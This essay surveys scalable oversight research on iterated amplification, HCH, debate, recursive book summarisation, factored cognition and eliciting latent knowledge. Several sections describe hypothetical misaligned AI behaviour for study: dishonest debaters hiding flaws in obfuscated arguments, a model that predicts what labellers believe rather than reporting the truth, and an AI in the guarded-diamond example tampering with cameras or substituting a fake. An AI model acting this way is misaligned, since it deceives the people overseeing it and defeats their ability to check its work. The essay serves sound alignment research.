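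They also started with a ready-made range of questions that covered every sub-question H might ask. In practice, a developer would have to assemble that range, and X might be unreliable on any kind of sub-question the developer left out. The training schedule also helped. Each task began with 8 items and grew towards 64 as X's accuracy passed 85%, though supervised learning needed the same gradual start.

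The experiments show that the training loop can be stable and computationally practical when H's method is correct. H's rules guaranteed a correct final answer whenever X's sub-answers were correct. If a person splits a question badly or weighs the sub-answers badly, the final answer could be wrong even when every sub-answer is correct.

### What distillation discards and what it should keep

Distillation discards the tree of sub-questions. X learns to go straight from question to answer, and may do so by a method quite unlike H's. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important, because splitting a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But a person can no longer follow H's reasoning step by step, and cannot tell from a correct answer for σ¹³(1) whether X halves the exponent, follows the cycle or uses a shortcut that fails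 on unusual permutations.

Distillation should keep both the answers and the goal behind them. For example, H might be comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of X can estimate the construction costs, the likely delays and how well each design serves different groups of people. H still has to decide how much a cheaper fare matters compared with a shorter journey. Nobody writes this value judgement down as a rule, but it affects every answer X trains on, and the hope is that X learns it along with the ability to do the work.

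Iterated amplification has no objective from outside the training loop, only H's sense of what makes a good answer. This is the main difference from expert iteration, the method used to train AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. In expert iteration, a neural network suggests moves, a search program looks ahead from those moves to find better ones, and the network trains to suggest the better moves directly. The search program has the same job as Amplify^H(X), but it has an outside objective because the rules of the game determine who won.

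Yudkowsky thought this was a serious gap. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better if it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, then runs that one for longer, and so on. If longer runs eventually stop improving the play, nothing inside the loop will reveal it. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people's answers to become good enough eventually.

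Another way to learn a goal is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from how people behave. Christiano and colleagues object that, on tasks too hard for people, this method needs a model of human thinking accurate enough to predict what people would prefer if their minds were less limited. Such a model would be extremely complex, and no amount of data could show which model is right, because nobody observes people's true preferences.

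Debate, another proposal from OpenAI, is closer to amplification. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. In both methods, AI systems answer sub-questions that help a person with a bigger one. In amplification, an independent copy of X with no stake in the final result answers each sub-question, while in debate a debater trained to defend one side answers it. The debater therefore has a reason to mislead, but its opponent has a reason to expose bad sub-answers. In amplification, nobody looks for them unless H assigns a copy of X to do so.

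### People consulting copies of themselves

If training were perfect, X would answer every question as H would with X's help. The X that H consults would also answer as H would with X's help, and so on without end. Christiano calls this ideal "Humans Consulting HCH" (HCH). *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes amplification as an attempt to approximate HCH, which it presents as a person who can keep delegating to AI copies of themselves.

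If each person consults two copies of X, X stands in for one person after the first round, three after the second and seven after the third. After n rounds it stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and about a million after twenty.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a model would reach HCH only with unlimited training data, size and training time. The ideal still matters because it is the method's target. For Hubinger, its main attraction is that people make all the decisions in it, and we can choose those people and how they work. He also thinks its abilities may be limited, because some hard problems might need a flash of insight that no tree of short consultations can reproduce.

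Another problem with the definition is that several different sets of answers might satisfy it, some of them strange, as a commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out. In an extreme case, a person passes every question on to a copy and repeats the reply. Any answer then fits the definition, because no one in the chain works anything out. The permutation task avoids this because every chain of questions ends in a look-up. The shortest-path task, where H asks X the same question H is trying to answer, has to rely on comparisons and random suggestions instead.

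### How errors accumulate

A larger team has more places where something can go wrong. Suppose each person's step in the tree fails with a fixed probability, the failures are independent, and one failure anywhere spoils the final answer. With two copies per person, the chance of a correct answer falls as follows:

| Rounds | Steps in the tree | Correct, with 1% failures | Correct, with 0.1% failures |
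|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This calculation is pessimistic because H can compare sub-answers and reject those that conflict, as the program did in the shortest-path task. X can also learn a general rule from mostly correct answers, which averages out random mistakes. That may be why the losses in the 2018 experiments were slight. Neither remedy helps much if all the copies make the same mistake.

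Yudkowsky worried about errors of that kind. He agreed that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as decent as that person, and found this the most interesting part of the proposal. But real imitations are inexact, and he thought the danger depended on how they differ from the person. A copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely fooled a human examiner could have any fault the examiner was unable to detect.

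Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. It would pass every test of whether it can solve the cube. In iterated amplification, the next model would imitate a group of such flawed copies, and the model after that would imitate a group of copies of the first group. He wanted a reason to believe that good intentions would be preserved through these repeated imitations.

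He also objected that, even if every copy were perfect, a large group of good people could carry out the steps of a computation that none of them understood, and their goodness would not affect what the computation did. Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system made of good parts must be good. He argued that harmful goals come from particular kinds of optimisation, so the task is to start with agents without such goals and combine them without introducing any.

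In response to the main objection, Christiano conceded that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan did not depend on it. He expected the copies to "mess up all over the place". He wanted to preserve their willingness to help, so that a less capable copy would do worse work but would not work against anyone. In comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he explained that the method is meant to prevent deliberate catastrophes but not catastrophic mistakes.

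Inspection is supposed to protect that willingness. Each new X should be weaker than the amplified system that trains it, so the amplified system can examine X's internal workings and search for inputs that would make X behave badly. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, most of the expected safety comes from this kind of oversight and relatively little from imitation. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if such inspection proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach could not work.

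One reader objected that an overseer might be good at finding faults in most models but miss the faults in the one it is currently training. Christiano answered that the overseer would be tested on the current model repeatedly, and that these tests might make up about half of its work. An overseer that kept failing them would therefore perform badly on average, and training would correct it. This works only if someone can tell when the overseer has failed, which is hardest for the subtle faults that worried Yudkowsky.

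I find Christiano's reply reasonable as a plan, but it replaces the problem of accurate copying with the problem of inspecting a neural network. The 2018 experiments did not test such inspection, since X was answering questions about permutations and had no opportunity to hide anything.

### Reducing errors by voting

Christiano had a separate answer to the accumulation of ordinary errors. In 2016 he proposed following each round of amplification with a step that makes the agent more reliable. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails with probability

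3ε² − 2ε³

For a failure rate of 1%, this is about 0.03%. The ten-round tree in the table would then give a correct answer about 74% of the time, compared with 0.003% without voting.

Voting takes time away from the work itself, so it makes the agent less capable. Suppose amplification raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while voting lowers ability by Δ and divides the error rate by R. The two steps together can make progress if

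Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For instance, a round of amplification might add 4 units of ability and triple the error rate, while a round of voting might reduce ability by 3 units and cut the error rate to a ninth. Two rounds of amplification followed by one round of voting would then add 5 units of ability and return the error rate to its starting level.

The copies also need to be able to recognise a good proposal. Christiano imagined a choice with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies cannot tell which answers are good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. A single bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also sway the vote. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed errors that grow with amplification and are hard to control as one way his approach might fail.

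### Tests with language models

Researchers have done more experiments on debate than on this form of amplification. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) mentions iterated amplification as one of several proposed methods, but the five earlier experiments it lists all tested debate. More recent work with language models tests parts of the amplification loop, usually without a person in H's role.

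Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested amplification without distillation. They had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempt each bug fix in SWE-bench Verified eight times. A selector then chose one attempt, using critics to reject bad attempts and a comparator to judge attempts in pairs. Single attempts solved 67.0% of the tasks, and the selected attempts solved 76.4%. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0% of tasks, so the selector achieved 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

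Their theory makes Christiano's condition about recognising good proposals more precise. Suppose a critic rejects a bad proposal with probability b, and the comparator prefers a good proposal to a bad one with probability ½ + s. With k proposals, m checks of each and r comparisons of each pair, the chance of choosing badly at one step is at most

P(no good proposal) + k² e^(−bm − 2rs²)

Over a task of L steps, the chance of failure is at most L times the largest chance at any one step. More proposals reduce the first term, and more checks and comparisons reduce the second. If s is zero and the critics are useless, more votes do not help. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a case much like Christiano's, in which all but one of the options are good and the selector has no information about which one is bad.

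Even a slight advantage helps in theory, but exploiting it can take many votes. In one test with a different model, the comparator's advantage s was 0.04, and giving it more information about the software raised this to 0.09. With the extra information, it achieved 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%. According to the formula's comparison term alone, reducing the chance of misjudging one pair to below 1% would take about 285 independent comparisons at an advantage of 0.09 and about 1,440 at 0.04. Repeated judgements by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so extra votes may help less than this. A selector that systematically prefers bad answers makes the results worse.

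*Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), from the company Deep Cogito, introduced language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained with the full loop of "iterated distillation and amplification". In amplification, a model spends more computation on a problem, for instance by reasoning at length, checking its answers or trying several times. In distillation, it learns to produce the improved result with less computation. The company reported that its models beat the best open models of the same size on most standard tests.

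Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. The model matched the latest version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, while using reasoning that was 60% shorter. Its training also scored the reasoning, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained X only on final answers. The results suggest that a model can absorb some of the benefit of longer thinking, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of the loop from those of the training data and the starting model.

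Deep Cogito's loop has no H, though the company calls the method an alignment strategy. In the 2018 design, H sets X's goal by choosing which sub-questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Without H, the goal has to come from whatever the company uses to decide that one answer is better than another.

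## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

The 2018 amplification experiments used a short program instead of a person and tested the method on puzzles rather than real work. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels and used paid people to supply the training signal. Judging a summary of a novel takes no special expertise, but the judge has to read the novel first, which took the labellers over 12 hours on average. The team wanted to train a good summariser without needing anyone to read the whole novel, and could then check the result by asking people who had read it.

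OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) called its project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. The system is now obsolete as a summariser, because it was built on GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while today's leading models can read a whole novel at once. It is still useful as evidence about what happens when people supervise a large task one small piece at a time.

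### A book as a tree

A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter ends or other breaks, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and the process repeats until one summary remains. For context on the story so far, the model's input at each step also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit, but nothing from later in the book.

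An average book had about 200 passages and 20 groups of passages. With the paper's limits on length, its tree looks roughly like this:

| Level | Summaries to write | Input to each | Longest summary (tokens) | All summaries at this level (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 200 | 600 tokens of the book | 128 | 25,600 |
| Groups | 20 | 10 passage summaries | 192 | 3,840 |
| Large sections | 3 | 6 or 7 group summaries | 384 | 1,152 |
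| Whole book | 1 | 3 section summaries | 384 | 384 |

The model writes 224 summaries to reduce 120,000 tokens to at most 384, a ratio of more than 300 to 1. It never has to summarise more than about 1,350 tokens at once. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a newsletter article, gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*, which has a smaller tree of summaries. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totalling 692 words, then one summary of 116 words.

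### Training one summary at a time

To prepare a training example, Wu and colleagues ran their best model on the lower levels of a tree and then picked one summary for people to work on. At first, labellers wrote that summary themselves, and the model learned to imitate what they wrote. Later, labellers compared two summaries that the model had written from the same input, and the team used their choices for RLHF, much as with InstructGPT.

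The team rewarded each summary separately, so the reward for a passage summary did not depend on how good the final summary was. They began with the opening passages of each book, added the first group summary once the passage summaries looked reasonable, and then moved to whole trees. This order helped because the model summarises its own summaries higher up the tree, and each round of training changes those summaries.

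Comparisons took less time than demonstrations. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to summarise it, but only 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, and could make three comparisons after one reading. In a test on opening passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal. Imitating demonstrations was a good way to get a passable model, but after that labellers' time was better spent comparing summaries.

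### Judging a summary without reading the book

Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, a short passage or a handful of shorter summaries, so they did not need to read the book. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

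Because labellers check each group summary only against the summaries it combines, they can approve every step above an original mistake. If a passage summary wrongly reports that a character has died, a group summary is accurate by the labeller's standard if it repeats the mistake and inaccurate if it silently corrects it.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the text when something seemed odd. This would have been closer to recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. In that method, people train a model on a task they can judge, use it as an assistant while judging a harder task, train a model on those judgements, and repeat. They take the assistant's work into account but do not treat it as the truth. Wu and colleagues chose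 the simpler version because their models could not take in enough text and because the version they preferred would have been harder for labellers.

### What readers of the books thought

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and wrote summaries. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

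Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the models did much worse than people. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation for the largest model (175 billion parameters) but helped the 6-billion-parameter model less.

Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings at any single level of the tree, as expected if errors build up. More surprisingly, training on whole trees worked no better than training on only the first group of passages in each book, and the last large model trained on whole trees was worse than the one before it. The researchers could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug, but they found that labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The human training signal was therefore weaker towards the top of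 the tree, where the model's earlier summaries were poorer.

The system did well on BookSum, a standard collection of books with reference summaries. ROUGE measures how many words or word pairs a summary shares with the reference, and BERTScore estimates how similar the two are in meaning.

| System | ROUGE-1 (words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on BookSum | 39.5 | 7.7 | 0.060 |
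| Sentences picked with the reference in view | 46.6 | 9.2 | 0.082 |
| Largest model, trained on first groups | 43.2 | 10.6 | 0.178 |
| Largest model, trained on whole trees | 41.5 | 10.5 | 0.182 |

These scores are for the combined summaries from one level below the top, because the final summaries were much shorter than the references. GPT-3's training data may also have included some BookSum texts. The ratings by people who had read unfamiliar books are better evidence, and they are less favourable.

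### What got lost between the parts

The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many other summaries read like lists of events.

Splitting books into parts directly caused some mistakes. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he had proposed marriage, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. Similarly, a detail that seems trivial in chapter two of a mystery novel may identify the murderer in chapter thirty. Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds slowly through hints, each too small for a chapter summary, so accurate summaries of every chapter could still miss the book's main theme.

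A small side experiment suggests that the model could keep some of the lost information when given a specific question. The researchers took 100 questions about books and film scripts and could answer 10 correctly from the final summaries. When they included the question in the model's instructions at every step of the tree, 29 of the results contained the correct answer. However, this required running the whole tree again for each question.

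The tree helps people find mistakes because they can trace a statement in the final summary back to the passage it came from. But the model also drew on what it had already learned, which can produce statements with no source in the tree. When the researchers changed the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

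### Judges who see one step of an argument

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested a related idea, which it called factored cognition, using people and no AI. The hope is that people can do complex thinking by splitting it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the rest. The task was to decide whether a claim about a film review was true.

An expert read the review and made a claim that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then defended it with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step, such as a small claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

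Judges did no better than chance when they saw no argument. With two-level arguments, the system accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. That result is fragile because the researchers chose the passing mark and the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the data. With a more ordinary choice, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

The mistakes resemble those in the book summaries. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which made the claim plausible. Elsewhere, the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review, Ought describes the pattern as

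P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The second expert could have answered this with the right quotation, but quotations had to be short and the evidence was often scattered. Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In one case, the main claim depended on a reviewer being glad that a banned film's political message was spreading, but the smaller claims covered only the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. The second expert could not point out this gap because they could reply only with quotations from the review.

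Ought expected larger trees with simpler steps to do better. Such trees would help when a step is too complicated for one judge, but it is less clear that they would help when the evidence is the overall effect of two paragraphs and no single sentence proves anything.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Nobody has time to check every step of a long argument, so the 2018 proposal for debate relied on an opponent to point out the bad step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe why this can fail. They ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem.

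They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that nobody has managed to factor. Simple tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still argue as follows:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two statements is false but cannot tell which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge would recognise this trick, because factoring is well known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

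Their recipe for such an argument is to choose a relevant claim that would be true about half the time even if the conclusion were wrong, argue that it supports the conclusion, and repeat. After enough repetitions some of the claims are almost certainly false, but the debater does not know which ones. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

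In one pair of honest arguments, less than half of each tree had about 30 steps, and the biggest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim to favour the honest side, and people are rarely that reliable.

The problem also limits amplification, where a person relies on sub-answers without seeing the work behind them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Earlier theory was more encouraging because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the bad step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the AI to write out. The AI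 can then show the judge only one path through the argument, and a flaw can lie on any other path.

A 2025 debate protocol tries to put a dishonest debater at a disadvantage when they don't know where the flaw in their own argument is. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability, and the prover has to say which probabilities are too high or too low. If 1,000 steps all have to be right and one is wrong, the estimator can give each step 99.9%. If the steps are treated as independent, the conclusion then has only about a 37% chance of being right. A prover who doesn't know which step is wrong can't reliably show which estimates are mistaken.

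The protocol's guarantee applies only to conclusions that still hold when these probabilities change slightly. It does not cover an honest argument with 1,000 essential steps, because the same slight doubt about each step would also undermine its conclusion. The protocol is progress against one dishonest strategy, but it does not show that people can verify the long, delicate arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. The result is also theoretical, and it is not yet known how well the protocol works with trained models.

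### Whether thinking can be split up

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people working on this approach underestimate how bad humans are at dividing up thinking. In an argument he described as deliberately one-sided, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and said that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people should expect it to fail. He argued that most people in real bureaucracies are trying to help, but good coordination is scarce.

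Wentworth pointed to a 2018 experiment by Ought's researchers, in which programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people. The organisers were more cautious than Wentworth about what this meant, since the programmers were inexperienced and many puzzles received little work. Ten minutes was also barely enough to read some of the notes, and a relay differs from a tree, where each person gets a self-contained question.

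Wentworth's critics replied that copies of one model, unlike employees, have no careers to protect. They added that developers can train an elaborate way of working into all the copies at once, whereas a company has to teach it to each new recruit. One critic had predicted the relay's poor results but was still hopeful about teams with more time per person. Wentworth answered that even small start-ups where everyone wants the same thing have trouble coordinating. He also worried that a large tree would favour persuasive messages. If a copy deep in the tree returns a false warning that sounds urgent and convincing, each copy above it may pass the warning on in good faith.

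Both sides agree that some work splits well, as factories show. Wentworth's strongest point is that a safety strategy based on splitting everything can fail because of one sub-problem that nobody can split. The relay is weak evidence for this. The book summaries are better evidence, because the labellers were experienced and the goal was simple, yet important information still disappeared. However, the summaries are not a fair test of the best possible method, because the program split books by length, regardless of what a reader would need to know. If an unexplained character appeared in chapter two, a better system would ask a copy that had read chapter one who the character was. One of the researchers later said that they should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions of this kind.

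### Models that can go back to the text

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long text outside the model and let the model write code to search it, extract pieces and call itself on them. Across four kinds of long task, GPT-5 did 26% better at the median with this method than with compaction, which condenses earlier material to make room for more. The method can handle inputs more than ten times as long as the model could otherwise read. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to use it, and the trained model beat the original by a median of 28%.

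Reading everything in one pass is simpler, but *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) notes that models get worse at combining information from across a document as it gets longer. It reports that on OOLONG, a test using long texts, the recursive method still performed well at a million tokens, while single-pass models had declined substantially.

Recursive calls hide information too. In the version that *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines, a call on a sub-problem returns only its answer, and none of its working goes back to the step that asked. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) writes the visible part of a complete record x as Π(x), with the rule

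Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

To recover a lost detail, the model has to make a new call or return to the source, because rereading the text it can already see won't reveal anything more. Unlike the 2021 system, it can do this, but only when it suspects that something is missing.

These methods are meant to produce better answers, and no person judges the steps. A model that can read a whole novel no longer needs the tree of summaries, but its supervisor still has 12 hours of reading to do. Local judging can save most of that time and still catch an invented event or a conclusion that does not follow from the text in front of the judge. It cannot reveal that the parts contradict one another, that something essential is missing, or that many small hints together imply a different story. A developer can pay a few people to read whole novels and see how often local judgements mislead, but nobody can make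 that check for work that no person can take in as a whole.

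## Honest answers or predicted human answers

A supervisor who cannot check a model's work might still be able to ask the model about it. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training a model to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. People supply answers only to questions they can answer reliably. The developers hope the model will then report just as accurately on everything else it has worked out. For example, if it buys a company's shares because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks about the company.

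Christiano called this the naive strategy. Its weakness is that a model can fit the training answers equally well by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person would say.

### Two models that agree until the labeller goes wrong

In 2021 Christiano described a model that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" Developers wait to see what happens, have people answer the questions, and train the model on many sets of video, question and answer.

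The intended model answers questions by reporting what it has worked out about the world. It consists of a world-model, which makes the predictions, and a translation from that world-model into ordinary language. The instrumental model has a similar world-model but uses it to predict what the human labeller would say. Suppose both models can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, and they are asked whether she will be blackmailed. The intended model answers yes. If the blackmailer would keep the labeller from finding out, the instrumental model answers no, even though its own predictions about Alice depend on the blackmail.

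Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model, one of which is that it may be much simpler. The intended model needs a great many rules to connect words to the contents of its world-model. The instrumental model needs far fewer, because a world-model that predicts people's behaviour already covers how they use words. The instrumental model only has to find the labeller's answer among those predictions.

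The other reason is that labellers make mistakes, and the instrumental model fits the training data better because it reproduces them. Suppose the intended model gives a probability of 1% to each mistaken label and the instrumental model gives nearly 100%. Each mistake then lowers the intended model's score, relative to the instrumental model's, by log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, in the usual measure of fit. Even if the intended model were simpler by 10,000 bits, about 1,500 such mistakes would cancel its advantage. More data of the same quality would contain more mistakes and so make the problem worse.

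### Making the translation pay for itself

Christiano proposed a remedy in three steps, though he expected few of its details to survive. He began by measuring a model's simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe it. If training favours simple models, each extra bit halves the chance that training will find the model. Both the intended model and the instrumental model contain a world-model of N bits, perhaps a trillion. In his example, the intended model needs another 10,000 bits to translate the world-model into language, while the instrumental model needs another 1,000 to point to the labeller's answer. Ordinary training would then favour the instrumental model.

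He suggested training one world-model with two "heads", separate output parts that use the same internal calculations. An intended head gives the true answer, and an instrumental head gives the labeller's answer. We can imagine building this model in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
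2. Fill in the rest of the world-model, keeping only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answered correctly. This takes N/2 − 10,000 bits.

The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model. The saving comes from the condition that the heads agree. Most random completions of the world-model would contain people who use words wrongly, and who might call a bicycle a train, so their answers would conflict with those of the intended head. Christiano supposed that only one in 2^10,000 completions would meet the condition. The condition therefore supplies 10,000 bits of information about people that the model would otherwise have to specify separately. Without this saving, the two-headed model would take N + 11,000 bits, more than either of its rivals.

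For a neural network, Christiano used distance from the starting parameters as a stand-in for complexity. If θ₀ is the starting setting, θ₁ the result of the first stage and θ₂ the final model, training would maximise

L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ)) dθ

L measures how well the model predicts the answers, C measures how much the two heads disagree, and λ sets the weight of disagreement. The integral is small if few settings near θ₁ make the heads agree, so the last term represents the bits saved by requiring agreement. Computing that term directly would require solving a second training problem for every θ₁ considered. Christiano hoped to avoid this by updating θ₁ and θ₂ in turn.

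At best, this step removes the instrumental model's advantage in simplicity. It also assumes that random people are no more likely to use language correctly than a random translation is.

### Labels that expose the labeller's mistakes

To give the intended model an advantage, Christiano added a second labelling process. In the simple process, a person on the scene answers questions about what is happening. In the complex process, investigators gather camera footage, computer records and many people's answers, and may consult AI systems before deciding. They can also label imagined situations, such as one in which a blackmailer fools the person on the scene.

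Developers use a small dataset, on which the simple process is right, to test whether the two heads agree. They train the main head on a larger dataset that also includes some cases where the complex process caught a mistake in the simple one. A main head that predicts the simple process fails on those cases. Christiano supposed that a head needs 1,000 bits to predict the simple process, 2,000 to predict the complex process and 10,000 to translate honestly. The pairs that fit the data then cost:

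| Main head | Other head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Simple process | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | Complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Intended | Intended | N + 10,000 |
| Complex process | Complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Complex process | Intended | N + 2,000 |
| Complex process | Simple process | Over N + 1,000, if agreement saves under 1,000 |

The simplest pair has an intended main head, as Christiano wanted. But this result requires the complex process to be harder to predict than the simple one. Otherwise, the model may learn to predict the more careful labellers. Christiano thought the complex process would be harder to predict if the investigators used AI systems as large as the model itself, because a model cannot easily simulate others of its own size.

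The final step deals with mistakes that even careful labellers miss. A person might glance into a room and overlook a partly hidden chair, and investigators who study the video might overlook it too. The wrong label does little harm if the model has not detected the chair either, but it does harm if the model could have given the right answer, because it trains the model not to. Christiano therefore suggested that labellers compare pairs of the model's answers and record a judgement only when one answer is clearly better.

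If the model has detected the chair, it may also be able to explain why the labellers missed it. They would only need to find the explanation plausible and withhold judgement, not verify it. But a model could learn to invent such explanations, and the rule would not penalise those that convinced the labellers. Christiano relied on the earlier steps to make such a model no easier to learn than an honest one.

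### Objections and doubts

One reader asked why the two heads would not become identical. Christiano had noticed the related problem that training can always make the heads agree by changing one to match the other, so the saving can never exceed the complexity of the intended head. Training might also make them agree by representing a world so simple that every question has a simple answer. To prevent this, he wanted to hold the intended head fixed while measuring disagreement, but this made the method harder to analyse.

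Another reader calculated that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference in bits between the two heads. The total would then be N + 2,000, and the instrumental model would still be favored. Christiano answered that the saving depends only on how rare it is for people to use language correctly, not on how many bits it takes to look up their answers. His reply is consistent with his assumptions, but his conclusion would reverse if one guessed number were wrong by a tenth.

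A more philosophical objection was that there may be no "real" answer. For example, a guard might reasonably report that no one entered a data centre even though an authorised employee had walked in. Christiano replied that he was concerned with clearer cases, such as an intruder who enters and then edits the surveillance records. We can tell that "no one entered" is wrong in that case without a general definition of honesty. His reply works for questions about intruders but not for "Is this good art?" Another reader pointed out that the right answer to that question depends on who is answering.

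Christiano soon decided that the proposal probably solved neither of the problems it addressed, though he remained fairly optimistic that some other method could. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he also wrote that many people who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to make capable models report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers doubt that this approach can work at all.

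He then found a version of the problem that his method did not seem to address. A person's picture of the world may be simpler than the translation between that picture and the model's. If so, the easiest way for the model to answer questions may be to predict what a camera will show and what a person would conclude from the footage. Tampering with the camera would make those answers wrong too.

### The guarded diamond

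*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Sequences that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera can produce footage that looks just as good as sequences that keep the diamond safe.

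The predictor has to account for tampering with a camera to predict what the camera will show afterwards. Information that a model uses but does not state in its answers is called latent knowledge. Developers could try to extract it by training a "reporter", an extra output component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They could also install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system could find ways round them.

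The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple situations, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is easy to see. Two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator might check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage. The two give different answers only when a more capable AI finds a trick that people cannot detect.

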